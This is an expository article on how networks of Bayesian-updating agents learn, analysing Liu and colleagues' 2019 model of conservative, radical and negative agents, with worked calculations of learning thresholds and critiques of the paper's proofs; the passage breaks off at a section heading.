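# Can a network learn more reliably than its members alone when some of them are cautious?

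## How people learn in a network, and what "more robust than learning alone" can mean

Social learning means forming beliefs from what other people think, say or do, as well as from one's own observations. A farmer considering a new seed looks at her own field and also asks her neighbours. Sociologists and statisticians had simple mathematical models of this process by the 1970s, and economists began studying it seriously in the early 1990s, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues recount in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). Engineers study much the same equations with sensors in place of people. All of them want to know when a connected group reaches the truth and whether the connections help.

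The question gets harder when some members misread their evidence. Liu, Yan and colleagues argued in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019) that "conservative" members, roughly those who read evidence cautiously, are the main reason a network reaches the truth, even when other members would go wrong alone. The importance of this result depends on how members would learn alone, how they combine their beliefs, and what "robust" means.

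### One person and one question

Suppose the farmer, Ada, wants to know only whether the new seed is better than the old. That unknown fact is the *state*, and it has two possible values, better and no better. Each season she plants the two seeds side by side and gets a high *signal* if the new seed wins or a low one if it loses. Signals are noisy because weather and soil also affect the result. Suppose the new seed is better and wins 80% of the time.

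Ada interprets a signal using her *signal model*, her estimate of how often each signal appears under each state. She expects high signals 80% of the time if the seed is better and 20% if it is not. She is *calibrated* because her figure for the true state matches the real frequency.

Bayes' rule tells her how to change her mind. It is simplest in odds, the probability of one state divided by the probability of the other:

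odds after the signal = odds before × (probability of the signal if the seed is better ÷ probability of the signal if it is no better)

A high signal multiplies Ada's odds on "better" by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and a low one by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼. One high and one low cancel, so only the difference between the number of highs and the number of lows matters. Ten typical signals, eight high and two low, leave a difference of six and multiply her odds by 4⁶ = 4,096. If she began at even odds, she now gives the truth a probability of 99.98%.

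Over a longer run, her odds grow without limit. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws settles at its expected value, so the share of high signals stays near 80% and the surplus of highs keeps growing. The economist Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), prove that a learner like Ada becomes certain of the true state whenever the signal is right more than half the time.

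### A lone learner with the wrong signal model

We have assumed that Ada has the frequencies right, which is a strong assumption. Her neighbour Ben thinks a better seed should win 95% of the time, and that a seed which is no better will still win 60% of the time, perhaps because farmers give new seed the best plots. A high signal multiplies his odds on "better" by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, about 1.58, and a low one divides them by 8. Eight highs raise his odds about fortyfold and two lows cut them by a factor of 64, so ten typical signals leave him a little more doubtful than he began. After a hundred, his odds are about 125 to 1 against the new seed being better, although it is. He concludes this after watching it win four times in five because he expects a better seed to win almost every time.

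In general, a lone learner ends up sure of the state whose predicted frequencies are closest to the real ones. Ben's case shows that "closest" cannot mean ordinary distance. The state that predicts 95% is 15 points from the real figure and the state that predicts 60% is 20 points from it, yet Ben ends up sure of the 60% state.

The measure that does work is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Write g(s) for the real frequency of signal s and q(s) for the frequency an agent predicts under some state. Then

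D(g‖q) = Σₛ g(s) · log [ g(s) ÷ q(s) ]

The divergence is a weighted average, over all signals, of the logarithm of the ratio between how often a signal really occurs and how often the agent predicted it would, with each signal weighted by its real frequency. It is zero when the prediction is exact and positive otherwise. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) uses it as a measure of fit directed from the data to the model. The divergence is large for an agent who thinks an event nearly impossible but sees it regularly, which is Ben's problem with low signals under "better".

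The reason this quantity decides the matter takes only a few steps. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each signal s adds log[ q_true(s) ÷ q_false(s) ] to the agent's log odds on the truth. By the law of large numbers, the average addition per signal settles at

Σₛ g(s) · log [ q_true(s) ÷ q_false(s) ] = D(g‖q_false) − D(g‖q_true)

After t signals, the log odds are therefore about t times this difference, which is positive if the true state fits better. The agent eventually becomes certain of whichever state fits better, even if that state is false. Its starting belief adds only a fixed amount to the log odds, so the effect of that belief becomes negligible as t grows, unless the agent began by ruling a state out altogether.

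The statistician Robert Berk proved the general version in 1966. Belief concentrates on the states on the agent's list whose predictions diverge least from the real frequencies. The theorem does not determine which state belief settles on when several fit equally well, and Jin (2026) tries to fill this gap in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*. Exact ties are rare enough to set aside when the list is finite and its states make distinct predictions.

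The table applies the rule to five agents who all see high signals 80% of the time and start at even odds. The divergences use natural logarithms.

| High signals expected if true / if false | Odds on the truth after ten typical signals | Divergence, true state | Divergence, false state | Ends up sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (Ada) | 4,096 to 1 | 0 | 0.832 | the truth |
| 60% / 40% | 11 to 1 | 0.092 | 0.335 | the truth |
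| 90% / 10% | 531,441 to 1 | 0.044 | 1.363 | the truth |
| 40% / 60% | 1 to 11 | 0.335 | 0.092 | the falsehood |
| 95% / 60% (Ben) | 1 to 1.6 | 0.140 | 0.092 | the falsehood |

Liu and colleagues use the second, third and fourth rows as their standard examples of a conservative, a "radical" and a "negative" agent, respectively. The radical agent reads too much into its evidence, and the negative agent, when learning alone, becomes sure of a falsehood. Ben is also negative, but because he expects the true state to produce stronger evidence than it does, not because he has the states backwards.

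The cautious agent and the one who overreads both learn the true state alone, and the overreader learns it much faster. Liu and colleagues prove that every agent for whom the true state fits best learns "in probability", meaning the chance that its belief is far from certainty at a given date shrinks to zero as the date gets later. They prove the stronger "almost sure" learning, in which belief goes to certainty and stays there, only for conservative agents. But the strong law of large numbers gives almost sure learning to both agents, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* states Berk's theorem in this form. Any difference in reliability between the two must therefore come from the network.

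A lone learner's certainty is also no evidence that its signal model is good. In one of Liang's examples, the agent sees only high signals, forever. Its model assumes that highs come at one of two frequencies, both below 100%, so the sequence becomes less and less probable under that model. The agent still grows ever surer of its favoured state, because Bayes' rule only compares the states in the model with one another.

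### Who listens to whom

Suppose Ada and Ben can now talk. A perfectly rational listener would have to work out which observations led to each neighbour's opinion, and whether two neighbours are both repeating a third. This becomes unmanageable as the network grows. Models of *non-Bayesian* social learning instead assume that people apply Bayes' rule to their own signals, treat each neighbour's current belief as a summary of all that the neighbour knows, and average their neighbours' beliefs with their own. People share their beliefs but not their signals or signal models.

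In these models, a network is a table of weights. Each row shows how one person divides their attention, and the weights in each row add up to 1.

| | Weight on Ada's belief | Weight on Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The weight a person puts on themselves is their *self-reliance*, written γ. A network is *strongly connected* if a chain of listening leads from every person to every other, so that everyone's evidence can reach everyone else. Most of the theorems require a strongly connected network and at least one person with some self-reliance, since two people who simply adopted each other's opinions would swap them forever.

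A person's *influence weight* is that person's long-run share of influence on the group's belief. People have influence when influential people listen to them, and the definition makes the circularity exact:

influence of j = Σᵢ (influence of i) × (weight i gives to j), with all the influences adding up to 1

In a strongly connected network with some self-reliance, exactly one set of numbers satisfies this. Ada's number is ¼ and Ben's is ¾, because Ada listens to Ben three times as much as he listens to her. Suppose both stop farming and only talk, with Ada at 90% that the seed is better and Ben at 50%. If they repeatedly average their probabilities, both approach ¼ × 90% + ¾ × 50% = 60%.

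The wisdom of crowds, the tendency of separate errors to cancel in an average, depends heavily on how the weights are spread. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied people who each receive one noisy signal and then average repeatedly. They showed that a large society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows. In the models that matter here, signals keep coming, so one unlucky signal to a prominent member does less harm, and the harm comes instead from a prominent member misreading every new signal.

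### Two ways of averaging

The rule for combining beliefs turns out to matter as much as the weights. *Arithmetic averaging* takes a weighted average of probabilities. Write uᵢ(θ) for person i's belief in state θ after applying Bayes' rule to the latest signal, bⱼ(θ) for neighbour j's belief, and aᵢⱼ for the weight i gives to j:

new bᵢ(θ) = γᵢ · uᵢ(θ) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · bⱼ(θ)

Liu and colleagues took this rule from earlier work by Jadbabaie, Sandroni and Tahbaz-Salehi. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, point out that the rule reduces to repeated averaging when there are no new signals and to Bayes' rule when there are no neighbours.

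*Geometric averaging*, also called the log-linear rule, averages logarithms instead, which amounts to multiplying powers:

new bᵢ(θ) = uᵢ(θ)^γᵢ × Πⱼ bⱼ(θ)^aᵢⱼ ÷ Zᵢ

Here Zᵢ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With two states, Zᵢ cancels out if we use odds instead of probabilities. The new odds are the person's own odds raised to the power γᵢ, times each neighbour's odds raised to the power of that neighbour's weight.

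Suppose Ada has seen her ten typical signals, so her odds on the truth are 4,096 to 1, or 99.98%, while Ben has seen nothing and is at even odds. Arithmetic averaging gives Ada 0.7 × 99.98% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 85%, which is odds of less than 6 to 1. Geometric averaging gives her odds of 4,096^0.7, about 338 to 1, or 99.7%. Once Ada is at 99.98%, further evidence can hardly raise her probability, so it hardly changes the arithmetic average, and her doubt cannot fall below 0.3 times Ben's, which is 15%. Her log odds have no upper limit, and a geometric average keeps 70% of them however large they become.

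Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* that geometric averaging has its own weakness. If one person gives a state probability zero, the product is zero whatever anybody else thinks. Under arithmetic averaging, a state survives as long as one person with any weight still believes in it a little. They also distinguish two versions of the timing. In the version Liu and colleagues use, people mix their own updated belief with their neighbours' beliefs from the previous round, and the network learns only if everybody has some self-reliance. If people average everyone's updated beliefs instead, one self-reliant member is enough.

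Both rules belong to a larger family. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) shows that members can use different rules from this family, change them over time, and still all learn the truth under certain conditions. One condition is that everybody's signal model is right, so the result does not cover Ben.

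### Four meanings of "more robust"

A network can be more robust than its members alone in four ways, and it may have one of these advantages without the others.

"More robust than learning alone" can mean *rescue*, where people who would fail alone succeed in a network. People can fail alone because their signals cannot settle the question or because they misread good evidence. In the first case, Ada's evidence might never separate the truth from false state B, and Ben's might never separate it from false state C, so each would stay undecided forever alone. Molavi and Jadbabaie showed that with arithmetic averaging, everyone in such a network learns the truth if the network is strongly connected, everybody has some self-reliance, somebody starts with some belief in the truth, and no false state looks exactly like the truth to all of them at once. However, their agents all have correct signal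 models. Rescuing someone who misreads good evidence is harder, because that person adds a new error to the network with every signal.

It may mean *tolerance*, that the group still reaches the truth when some of its members are wrong. In a network that ends in agreement, tolerance and rescue occur together, because Ben can end up with the truth only if Ada does too. They differ in whether we compare the network with Ben alone or with Ada alone. Ben alone ends up certain of a falsehood, so the network cannot leave him with a worse final belief, whereas Ada alone is bound to learn the truth, so it cannot leave her with a better one. The same network can be more reliable than Ben and less reliable than Ada, so whether it is more reliable than "its members alone" depends on which member is meant.

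*Stability* means that small errors have little effect. A calibrated person learning alone has it. If Ada's 80% were really 78%, the true state would still fit far better than the false one. Agreement between two people can be much more fragile, as in an example by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz that Liang's notes work through. Two people watch the same signals. One is sure that highs come 80% of the time in one state and 20% in the other, and the second is sure of 70% and 30%. If highs settle at 80%, both become certain of the same state. Now suppose each also gives a small probability to every other frequency. The first person still becomes almost certain. The second finds 80% equally unexpected under both states and drifts back to his starting belief. This happens however small that probability is. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar fragility among people who act one after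 another and copy their predecessors, where a little new information can overturn settled behaviour.

Last, it may mean *speed*. Oukaci and colleagues prove, again for people with correct signal models, that no way of combining beliefs lets a group learn faster than the information its members receive allows. A poorly informed member can still learn faster by following a well-informed one. But in the family of rules they study, a single uninformed member can slow the whole network to less than an exponential pace, meaning that its remaining doubt no longer shrinks by a steady factor each round. Kayaalp and colleagues found that geometric averaging is faster than arithmetic averaging unless everyone sees exactly the same data. Liu and colleagues report that in their model, conservative agents ensure that the truth is learned, but more slowly.

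## A 2019 model in which cautious agents outnumber mistaken ones

The claim that cautious members can lead a network to the truth comes from changing one assumption in an older theorem. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2011) proved that a strongly connected network whose members average their beliefs arithmetically learns the true state, provided that everyone reads their own signals accurately and that the group's signals together can rule out every false state. Liu and colleagues kept the network and the averaging but let people misread their signals.

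### The theorem about accurate readers

The older theorem is stronger than it may look. In one of its examples, almost everyone listens to a broadcaster whose signals are pure noise and who initially gives the truth no chance. One obscure member receives useful signals, and another obscure member starts with a little belief in the truth. Everyone drifts towards the broadcaster's opinion in the early rounds, but they all end up certain of the truth because the broadcaster listens slightly to the others and useful signals keep arriving.

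Influence has to run both ways. If Ben learns nothing and ignores Ada, he passes his doubt to her again every round, even if a single signal would have made her certain of the truth on her own. So a network can impair learning even for people who make no mistake about their evidence.

The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, an accurate reader's belief in the truth never falls on average, wherever it starts. Suppose Ada, with her accurate 80/20 model, is at 50%. A high signal takes her to 80% and a low one to 20%. Highs come 80% of the time, so her belief after the next signal will average 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Averaging with neighbours then moves belief around the network but leaves the influence-weighted average unchanged. That average therefore drifts upwards, and since it cannot pass 100%, it has to settle somewhere.

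It can settle only when further signals bring no gain on average, which for an accurate reader means that her forecasts already match the real frequencies. By then, her belief in any false state that her signals contradict must have fallen to zero. The same must be true of everyone she listens to, or listening to them would raise her own belief in it again. Repeating this argument along the chains of listening shows that everyone's belief in the false state falls to zero.

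### Three kinds of agent

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that each agent knows how often its signals appear under the true state. They argue that people may lack this knowledge or have a temperament that affects how they interpret what they see. Agents still combine beliefs by arithmetic averaging, and in the simulations they all have the same self-reliance γ and give their neighbours equal weight. An agent with the wrong signal model applies it to every new signal and never revises it. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides place such models in a line of research that treats misreadings as permanent.

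The model sorts agents into three types. For a given signal and false state, the *wrong-to-right ratio*, R, is the probability the agent assigns to the signal under the false state divided by the probability it assigns under the true state. Seeing the signal multiplies the agent's odds on the false state over the true one by R. An agent is *conservative* if the average of R, weighted by the real frequencies of the signals, is below 1 for every false state. It is *radical* if the true state fits its signals best, so that it would learn the truth alone, but the average is above 1 for some false state. It is *negative* if a false state fits its signals best.

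When an agent is nearly sure of the truth, one more signal multiplies its remaining doubt by about R, so the average of R is about the average factor by which a signal changes that doubt.

The first three rows below are Liu and colleagues' standard examples, again with highs at 80% and even starting odds.

| High signals expected if true / if false | R after a high | R after a low | Odds on the truth after ten typical signals | Average R | Type |
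|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 11 to 1 | 0.83 | conservative |
| 90% / 10% | 0.11 | 9 | 531,441 to 1 | 1.89 | radical |
| 40% / 60% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 to 11 | 1.33 | negative |
| 80% / 20% | 0.25 | 4 | 4,096 to 1 | 1 | calibrated |
| 79% / 1% | 0.01 | 4.7 | 68 trillion to 1 | 0.95 | conservative |
| 81% / 75% | 0.93 | 1.3 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.004 | radical |

The radical agent's row looks contradictory because ten typical signals leave the agent almost certain of the truth, yet its doubt grows on average. Most signals cut the doubt to a ninth, but one in five multiplies it by nine, and a few unlucky runs of low signals produce doubts large enough to dominate the average. These rare runs matter little to a lone agent, because its odds multiply over time and the typical run determines where they end up. In a network, members add up one another's probabilities every round, so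 a few large doubts reach everybody.

### What "conservative" means with two signals

With two states and two signals the definition becomes very simple. Let g be the real frequency of the high signal, a the frequency the agent predicts under the true state, and b the frequency it predicts under the false one. Then

average R = g × (b ÷ a) + (1 − g) × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)

Subtracting 1 and collecting terms gives

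average R − 1 = (a − g)(a − b) ÷ [a(1 − a)]

The denominator is always positive, so the agent is conservative exactly when (a − g)(a − b) is negative, which happens when a lies strictly between b and g. A conservative agent's estimate for the true state is therefore wrong in the direction of its estimate for the false state, and it expects the true state to produce weaker evidence than it does. The 60/40 agent expects highs 60% of the time in the true state, which lies between the actual rate of 80% and the 40% it expects in the false state. A calibrated agent has a = g and an average R of exactly 1, so it is neither conservative nor radical.

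Liu and colleagues chose the word "conservative" because it suggests someone "more cautious and less arbitrary in decision-making". This fits their standard example, in which Ada would become conservative by shrinking both figures in her accurate 80/20 model towards 50% and so discounting every signal. But the last two rows of the table show that how strongly an agent reacts to signals does not determine its type. The 79/1 agent is conservative, although a single high signal multiplies its odds on the truth by 79 and ten typical signals make it far surer than the radical agent. The 81/75 agent is radical, although it hardly responds to any signal.

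"Discounting extreme signals" therefore describes conservative agents only in part. The average of R must stay below 1, so no single signal can contribute more than 1 to it, and a low signal that turns up one time in five must have an R below 5. A conservative agent therefore cannot treat a misleading signal as stronger evidence than its rarity allows, but nothing limits how much weight it gives to a signal that points the right way. The limit on misleading signals is also necessary but not sufficient, since the 81/75 agent meets it easily without being conservative.

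Reacting weakly to evidence is different from being conservative in Liu's sense. *Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2010) studies a lone learner who has the right signal model but moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. This learner's forecasts are still certain to become accurate over time, as long as the size of the step does not depend on the signal just seen. A learner who overshoots Bayes' rule may instead settle on a falsehood. Liu's conservative agent applies Bayes' rule in full, but to a wrong signal model.

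Once everyone in a network holds nearly the same belief, the average of an agent's neighbours' beliefs is roughly the agent's previous belief. The network rule then becomes Epstein and colleagues' rule for weak reaction, with γ as the step size. Every agent in a network with low self-reliance reacts weakly, whatever its type.

Being conservative also leaves a margin for error. The 60/40 agent stays conservative whenever the true state produces highs more than 60% of the time, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of the real figure. An agent with the correct figure of 80% has no such margin, because it becomes radical if noise moves its figure to 81%. Liu and colleagues count this among the model's fragilities.

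### Why a network of conservative agents learns

Liu and colleagues prove (their Proposition 3) that if every member of a strongly connected network is conservative, all of them become certain of the truth with probability 1. The proof follows the older one, with the conservative condition in place of accuracy. The next table gives the average belief in the truth after one more signal, for agents who begin at 50% and at 99%.

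| Agent | Starting from 50% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (80/20) | 68% | 99.02% |
| Conservative (60/40) | 56% | 99.17% |
| Radical (90/10) | 74% | 98.24% |
| Negative (40/60) | 44% | 98.67% |

The calibrated and conservative agents gain on average in both columns. The radical agent gains when it is unsure but loses when it is nearly sure, so a network of only radical agents cannot finish learning.

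For a conservative agent, the gain is guaranteed at every level of belief. Before a signal arrives, the agent forecasts how likely it is by averaging its predictions under the different states, weighted by its belief in each. The ratio of this forecast to the prediction under the true state averages below 1 over the real signal frequencies, because the true state contributes its weight and each false state contributes its weight times an average R below 1. Bayes' rule multiplies belief in the truth by the inverse of this ratio. The average of an inverse is at least the inverse of the average, so the average multiplier is above 1.

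The influence-weighted belief in the truth then drifts upwards and has to settle. It cannot settle while anyone has both some belief in the truth and some doubt, because that person would still be gaining. The proof must also show that belief does not settle at zero. The published proof omits this step, but the theorem still holds because the older proof applies the same argument to the logarithm of belief, and this works for conservative agents too. The logarithm also drifts upwards and settles at a finite value, so belief in the truth stays away from zero.

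The theorem no longer needs the condition that the group's signals can jointly rule out every false state, because each conservative agent can do so alone. But every member of an all-conservative network would have learned the truth in isolation, so the theorem shows that the network does not harm them, not that it rescues anyone. The claim that cautious members rescue mistaken ones concerns mixed networks, for which Liu and colleagues offer a simulation instead of a theorem.

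### Ninety conservative agents and ten negative ones

Liu and colleagues simulate 100 agents. They link each pair at random with a probability of about one in ten, so an agent has around ten neighbours, and make sure the network is connected. The agents start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each sees its own signals, which are high 80% of the time. Ninety agents have the 60/40 model and ten have the 40/60 model. Liu and colleagues call the ten "radical" in the text, but 40/60 is the negative model in their table, and they label the ten as negative in the figure's caption.

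All 100 agents come to believe the truth when self-reliance is 0.1 or 0.5, and they do so faster at 0.5. At a third, higher value, the network stays uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since negative agents who attend mostly to themselves get little help from their neighbours. At the two lower values, ten agents who would each have become sure of a falsehood on their own end up believing the truth, which supports the claim that a network can correct its mistaken members. However, the simulation covers only one mixture of types and one pair of signal models. The paper gives no threshold for either the mixture or the self-reliance, though both can be derived from the model's rule with short calculations.

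Suppose that the network is large, that each agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the whole, and that self-reliance is low. Averaging then keeps everyone's beliefs close together. Suppose also that the group is already close to the truth, so that everyone has about the same small doubt. In the next round a fraction 1 − γ of an agent's doubt comes from its neighbours unchanged, and the remaining fraction γ goes through Bayes' rule, which multiplies it by R. Over many agents the chance differences in R cancel, so

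doubt next round ≈ doubt now × [1 − γ + γ × (average R over all members)]

The doubt shrinks if the average R over all members is below 1. R is 5/6 for a conservative agent and 4/3 for a negative one. If p is the conservative share, the condition is (5/6)p + (4/3)(1 − p) < 1, or p > 2/3, so a simple majority of conservative agents is not enough with these signal models. If ninety of a hundred agents are conservative, the average is 0.88.

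Below the limit, the outcome depends on how far the conservative share, p, falls. A 40/60 agent responds to a high signal as a 60/40 agent responds to a low one, so a mixed group behaves like a crowd of 60/40 agents who see an encouraging signal with frequency 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). If 60% of the members are conservative, that frequency is 56%, which is what a 60/40 agent who is 80% sure of the truth would expect. Beliefs therefore hover around 80% and never become certain. In general they hover around 3p − 1, which falls to zero when p is one third. Below that share, the group becomes sure of the falsehood.

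Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, found something similar for a lone investor who reacts weakly to evidence and considers only wrong models. If a blend of those models forecasts better than any one of them, the investor's beliefs can stay blended, and the investor then forecasts better than a strict Bayesian, who settles on one model.

The two-thirds figure is a share of influence, not of headcount. The average R in the condition weights each agent by its influence, so a single negative agent with more than a third of the influence can stop ninety-nine conservative ones from becoming certain.

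The calculation also shows why Liu and colleagues single out conservative agents over accurate ones. If ninety calibrated agents, whose average R is 1, replace the ninety conservative ones, they have no surplus to offset the ten negative agents. The group's average R is then 1.03, and its doubt stops shrinking at about 1.7%, where the small gains of the calibrated agents balance the losses of the negative ones. The conservative agents can take the group all the way to certainty, but for most purposes a group that is 98% sure of the truth has learned it, so caution has only a small advantage over accuracy in this example.

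### How self-reliant a mistaken agent can be

The two-thirds share assumes low self-reliance. As γ rises, negative agents hold on to more doubt than their neighbours, and the network needs more conservative members to absorb it. The threshold is the share at which the group's average doubt stays constant. Call that average D. A conservative agent's doubt c then satisfies c = γ(5/6)c + (1 − γ)D, and a negative agent's doubt n satisfies n = γ(4/3)n + (1 − γ)D. Solving for both and requiring that they average out to D gives

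conservative share needed = (6 − 5γ) ÷ [9(1 − γ)]

| Self-reliance γ | Conservative share needed |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 93% |
| 0.75 | 100% |

For a network that is 90% conservative, the formula gives a self-reliance limit of about 0.68. This is consistent with the simulation, which succeeded at 0.1 and 0.5 and failed at a higher value.

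The limit on γ is slightly higher, about 0.78 rather than the table's 0.75, for a single negative agent whose neighbours are already certain of the truth. Each round, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's small belief in the falsehood by R, and mixing with its neighbours multiplies it by γ. Over ten typical signals, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by 1.5⁶, about 11.4, and mixing multiplies it by γ¹⁰. The belief shrinks if 11.4 × γ¹⁰ is below 1, which requires γ to be below about 0.78. Above that, the belief grows faster than the neighbours can correct it. The table's limit is lower because it follows the average doubt of many negative agents, and a few on unlucky runs raise the average above what is typical.

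The limit depends on how badly the agent misreads its evidence. Ben, with his 95/60 model, drifts from the truth only slowly when he learns alone, and the same calculation gives him a limit of about 0.95. His self-reliance in the first section was 0.9, which is below this limit, so the 10% of his attention that he gives Ada would be enough to correct him if she were certain and paid no attention to him.

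### The price in speed

Jadbabaie and colleagues left open how fast their networks learn. Molavi and Jadbabaie later showed that accurate readers learn exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the network and the signals, and Kayaalp and colleagues confirm this for both ways of averaging. An exponential rate can still be slow, and Liu and colleagues concede that conservative and calibrated agents learn more slowly in the network than alone.

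They also propose a ceiling on the speed (their Proposition 5). Suppose all members are conservative and share the same self-reliance. The total belief in false states then shrinks, in the long run, at an exponential rate of at most

γ × (influence-weighted average of |log(average R)|)

taken for whichever false state is hardest to rule out. For the 60/40 agents this is 0.18γ. The last step of the proof is faulty. It replaces the average of log R with the logarithm of average R, which is smaller in size, and so lowers the ceiling without justification. The stated ceiling would also drop to zero as agents approached calibration, and that conflicts with Molavi and Jadbabaie's result.

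The steps before the error establish a higher ceiling, γ times the influence-weighted average of the speeds at which the members would learn alone. For 60/40 agents it is 0.24γ. Since γ is below 1, this ceiling is enough to show that identical agents learn more slowly together than each would alone.

The faulty formula is still a good approximation for large networks. If everyone is a 60/40 agent, doubt in such a network is multiplied by about 1 − γ/6 each round. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with many different conservative signal models, at a self-reliance of 0.5 for 50 rounds, and found that learning speed rose almost in proportion to |log(average R)|. Calibrated agents rank lowest on that scale because their average R is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

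This reverses the ranking for agents learning alone, where a calibrated 80/20 agent typically reaches 99% belief in the truth after five or six signals and the 60/40 agent needs about nineteen. The next table shows the same large-network calculation for groups of identical agents that start at 50% and have a self-reliance of 0.1.

| Group | Rounds to 90% | Rounds to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All calibrated (80/20) | about 60 | about 500 |
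| All conservative (60/40) | about 110 | about 250 |

The calibrated group has less doubt than the conservative group until about round 180, when both are at about 3%. By then the calibrated group is improving very slowly, because an agent who reads signals accurately and is nearly sure gains almost nothing on average from another one. The conservative group keeps removing a steady fraction of its doubt. Both groups learn far more slowly than a lone learner, even though a network of 100 agents receives 100 signals every round. This is because agents who average probabilities with low self-reliance learn only a tenth of what they otherwise would from each signal.

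Higher self-reliance (a larger γ) recovers some of the speed but makes negative agents harder to correct, so simply raising γ to 0.8 to save time would not work in the 90/10 network. Liu and colleagues recommend giving neighbours enough weight, which they call avoiding overconfidence, and accept the delay in exchange for a better long-run result.

They also recommend that agents "be more conservative" by moving their predictions for the two most likely states closer together, especially when their neighbours disagree with them. The advice is attractive because an agent cannot know its own type without knowing the real frequencies. A 90/10 agent that moves to 70/30 changes from radical to conservative. A 40/60 agent that moves to 45/55 remains negative but does less harm, as its average R falls from 1.33 to 1.14. However, moving the predictions together does not always make an agent conservative.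 Someone who expects highs 95% of the time under the truth and 85% under the falsehood can bring both figures as close to 90% as they like, but the figure for the truth will still be above the real 80%. That person would have to learn that highs are less common than they think, which no agent in this model can do.

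## A network made up of agents who overread the evidence

Negative agents, who would go wrong alone, are an obvious danger to a network. Liu and colleagues argue that radical agents, who overread their evidence but would each learn the truth alone, are a danger too. Their Proposition 4 states that if every member of a strongly connected network is radical, all of them remain uncertain forever. Connecting such agents would then prevent them from learning the truth. The proposition holds for large, well-mixed networks but fails for some small ones, and the published proof does not establish it for either.

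### One hundred radical agents

The simulation keeps the earlier set-up of 100 agents but gives them all the 90/10 model. At low self-reliance, the agents come to hold nearly the same belief, but that belief keeps fluctuating and never reaches certainty. At high self-reliance, the average belief in the truth stays high after about 300 rounds, but at any moment a few agents think the truth unlikely. The network does not become sure of the falsehood at either level of self-reliance.

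Liu and colleagues give no figure for where the shared belief settles at low self-reliance, but their update rule implies one. Belief stops drifting when an agent's forecast of the next signal matches the real frequencies. A 90/10 agent with belief b in the truth forecasts highs with probability 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b), which matches the real frequency of 80% when b is 87.5%. Belief rises on average below that level and falls above it, so a large group's belief stays around 87.5%.

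After ten signals, a lone radical agent is typically almost certain of the truth, while members of the network are much less sure of it. However, once the lone agent is certain, it wrongly forecasts highs 90% of the time, while the network's forecast is right. Massari's under-reacting investor gains in the same way from never settling on one model.

### An argument that proves too much

The proof of Proposition 4 assumes that the network learns the truth and derives a contradiction. If the network learns the truth, all its members approach certainty, so their beliefs approach one another, and Liu and colleagues treat them as equal. But a radical agent that is nearly sure of the truth becomes less confident on average with each new signal, and neighbours who share its belief do not reverse this. Because belief in the truth falls on average whenever it is close to 1, Liu and colleagues conclude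 that it cannot converge to 1.

The conclusion does not follow, because the same reasoning applies to an agent with a self-reliance of 1, who listens to nobody. That agent's belief also drifts down on average near certainty, yet the agent learns the truth with probability 1.

This is possible because a few unlucky runs dominate the average doubt. Suppose a lone 90/10 agent starts with a doubt of one in a billion and sees five more signals. Its doubt falls to a ninth after each high and grows ninefold after each low. About 74% of the time, at most one signal is low and the doubt shrinks by a factor of at least 729. Yet the average doubt grows 24-fold. Nearly four fifths of that average comes from the 1-in-3,125 chance that all five signals are low, which makes the doubt grow 59,049-fold. As more signals arrive, the average depends on increasingly rare unlucky runs, while the agent's actual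 doubt goes to zero.

### The typical growth of a small doubt

A doubt that changes by multiplication grows or shrinks in the long run according to the average of the logarithm of the factor. This is its *typical growth rate*. For the lone radical agent, the factor is the wrong-to-right ratio, R:

0.8 × log(1/9) + 0.2 × log 9 = −1.32 per signal

Each signal typically cuts the doubt to about a quarter of its size. The average of R, by contrast, is 1.89.

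Liu and colleagues do not calculate this rate for a network, but it is easy to find for the case in their proof. If an agent's neighbours share its last belief, one round multiplies a small doubt by 1 − γ + γR, so

typical growth rate = average of log(1 − γ + γR)

With a self-reliance of 0.5, a high multiplies the doubt by 0.56 and a low multiplies it by 5. The doubt's growth rate is −0.15, so it dies out. With a self-reliance of 0.1, a high multiplies the doubt by 0.91 and a low by 1.8. The growth rate is +0.04, so the doubt grows. Even if beliefs are equal, as the proof assumes, radical agents therefore fail only when their self-reliance is low, here below about 0.29.

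Beliefs stay exactly equal only if everyone sees the same signals. With separate signals, Proposition 4 is still false for some networks. Take two radical agents who listen to each other and have a self-reliance of 0.9. When both see highs, which happens 64% of the time, their combined doubt falls to a fifth. Otherwise it grows at most 8.2-fold. The typical growth rate is therefore at most

0.64 × log 0.2 + 0.36 × log 8.2 = −0.27

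and the pair learns the truth. A self-reliance close enough to 1 has the same effect in any finite network, although it has to be closer to 1 when agents have many neighbours.

### Why averaging revives a wrong belief

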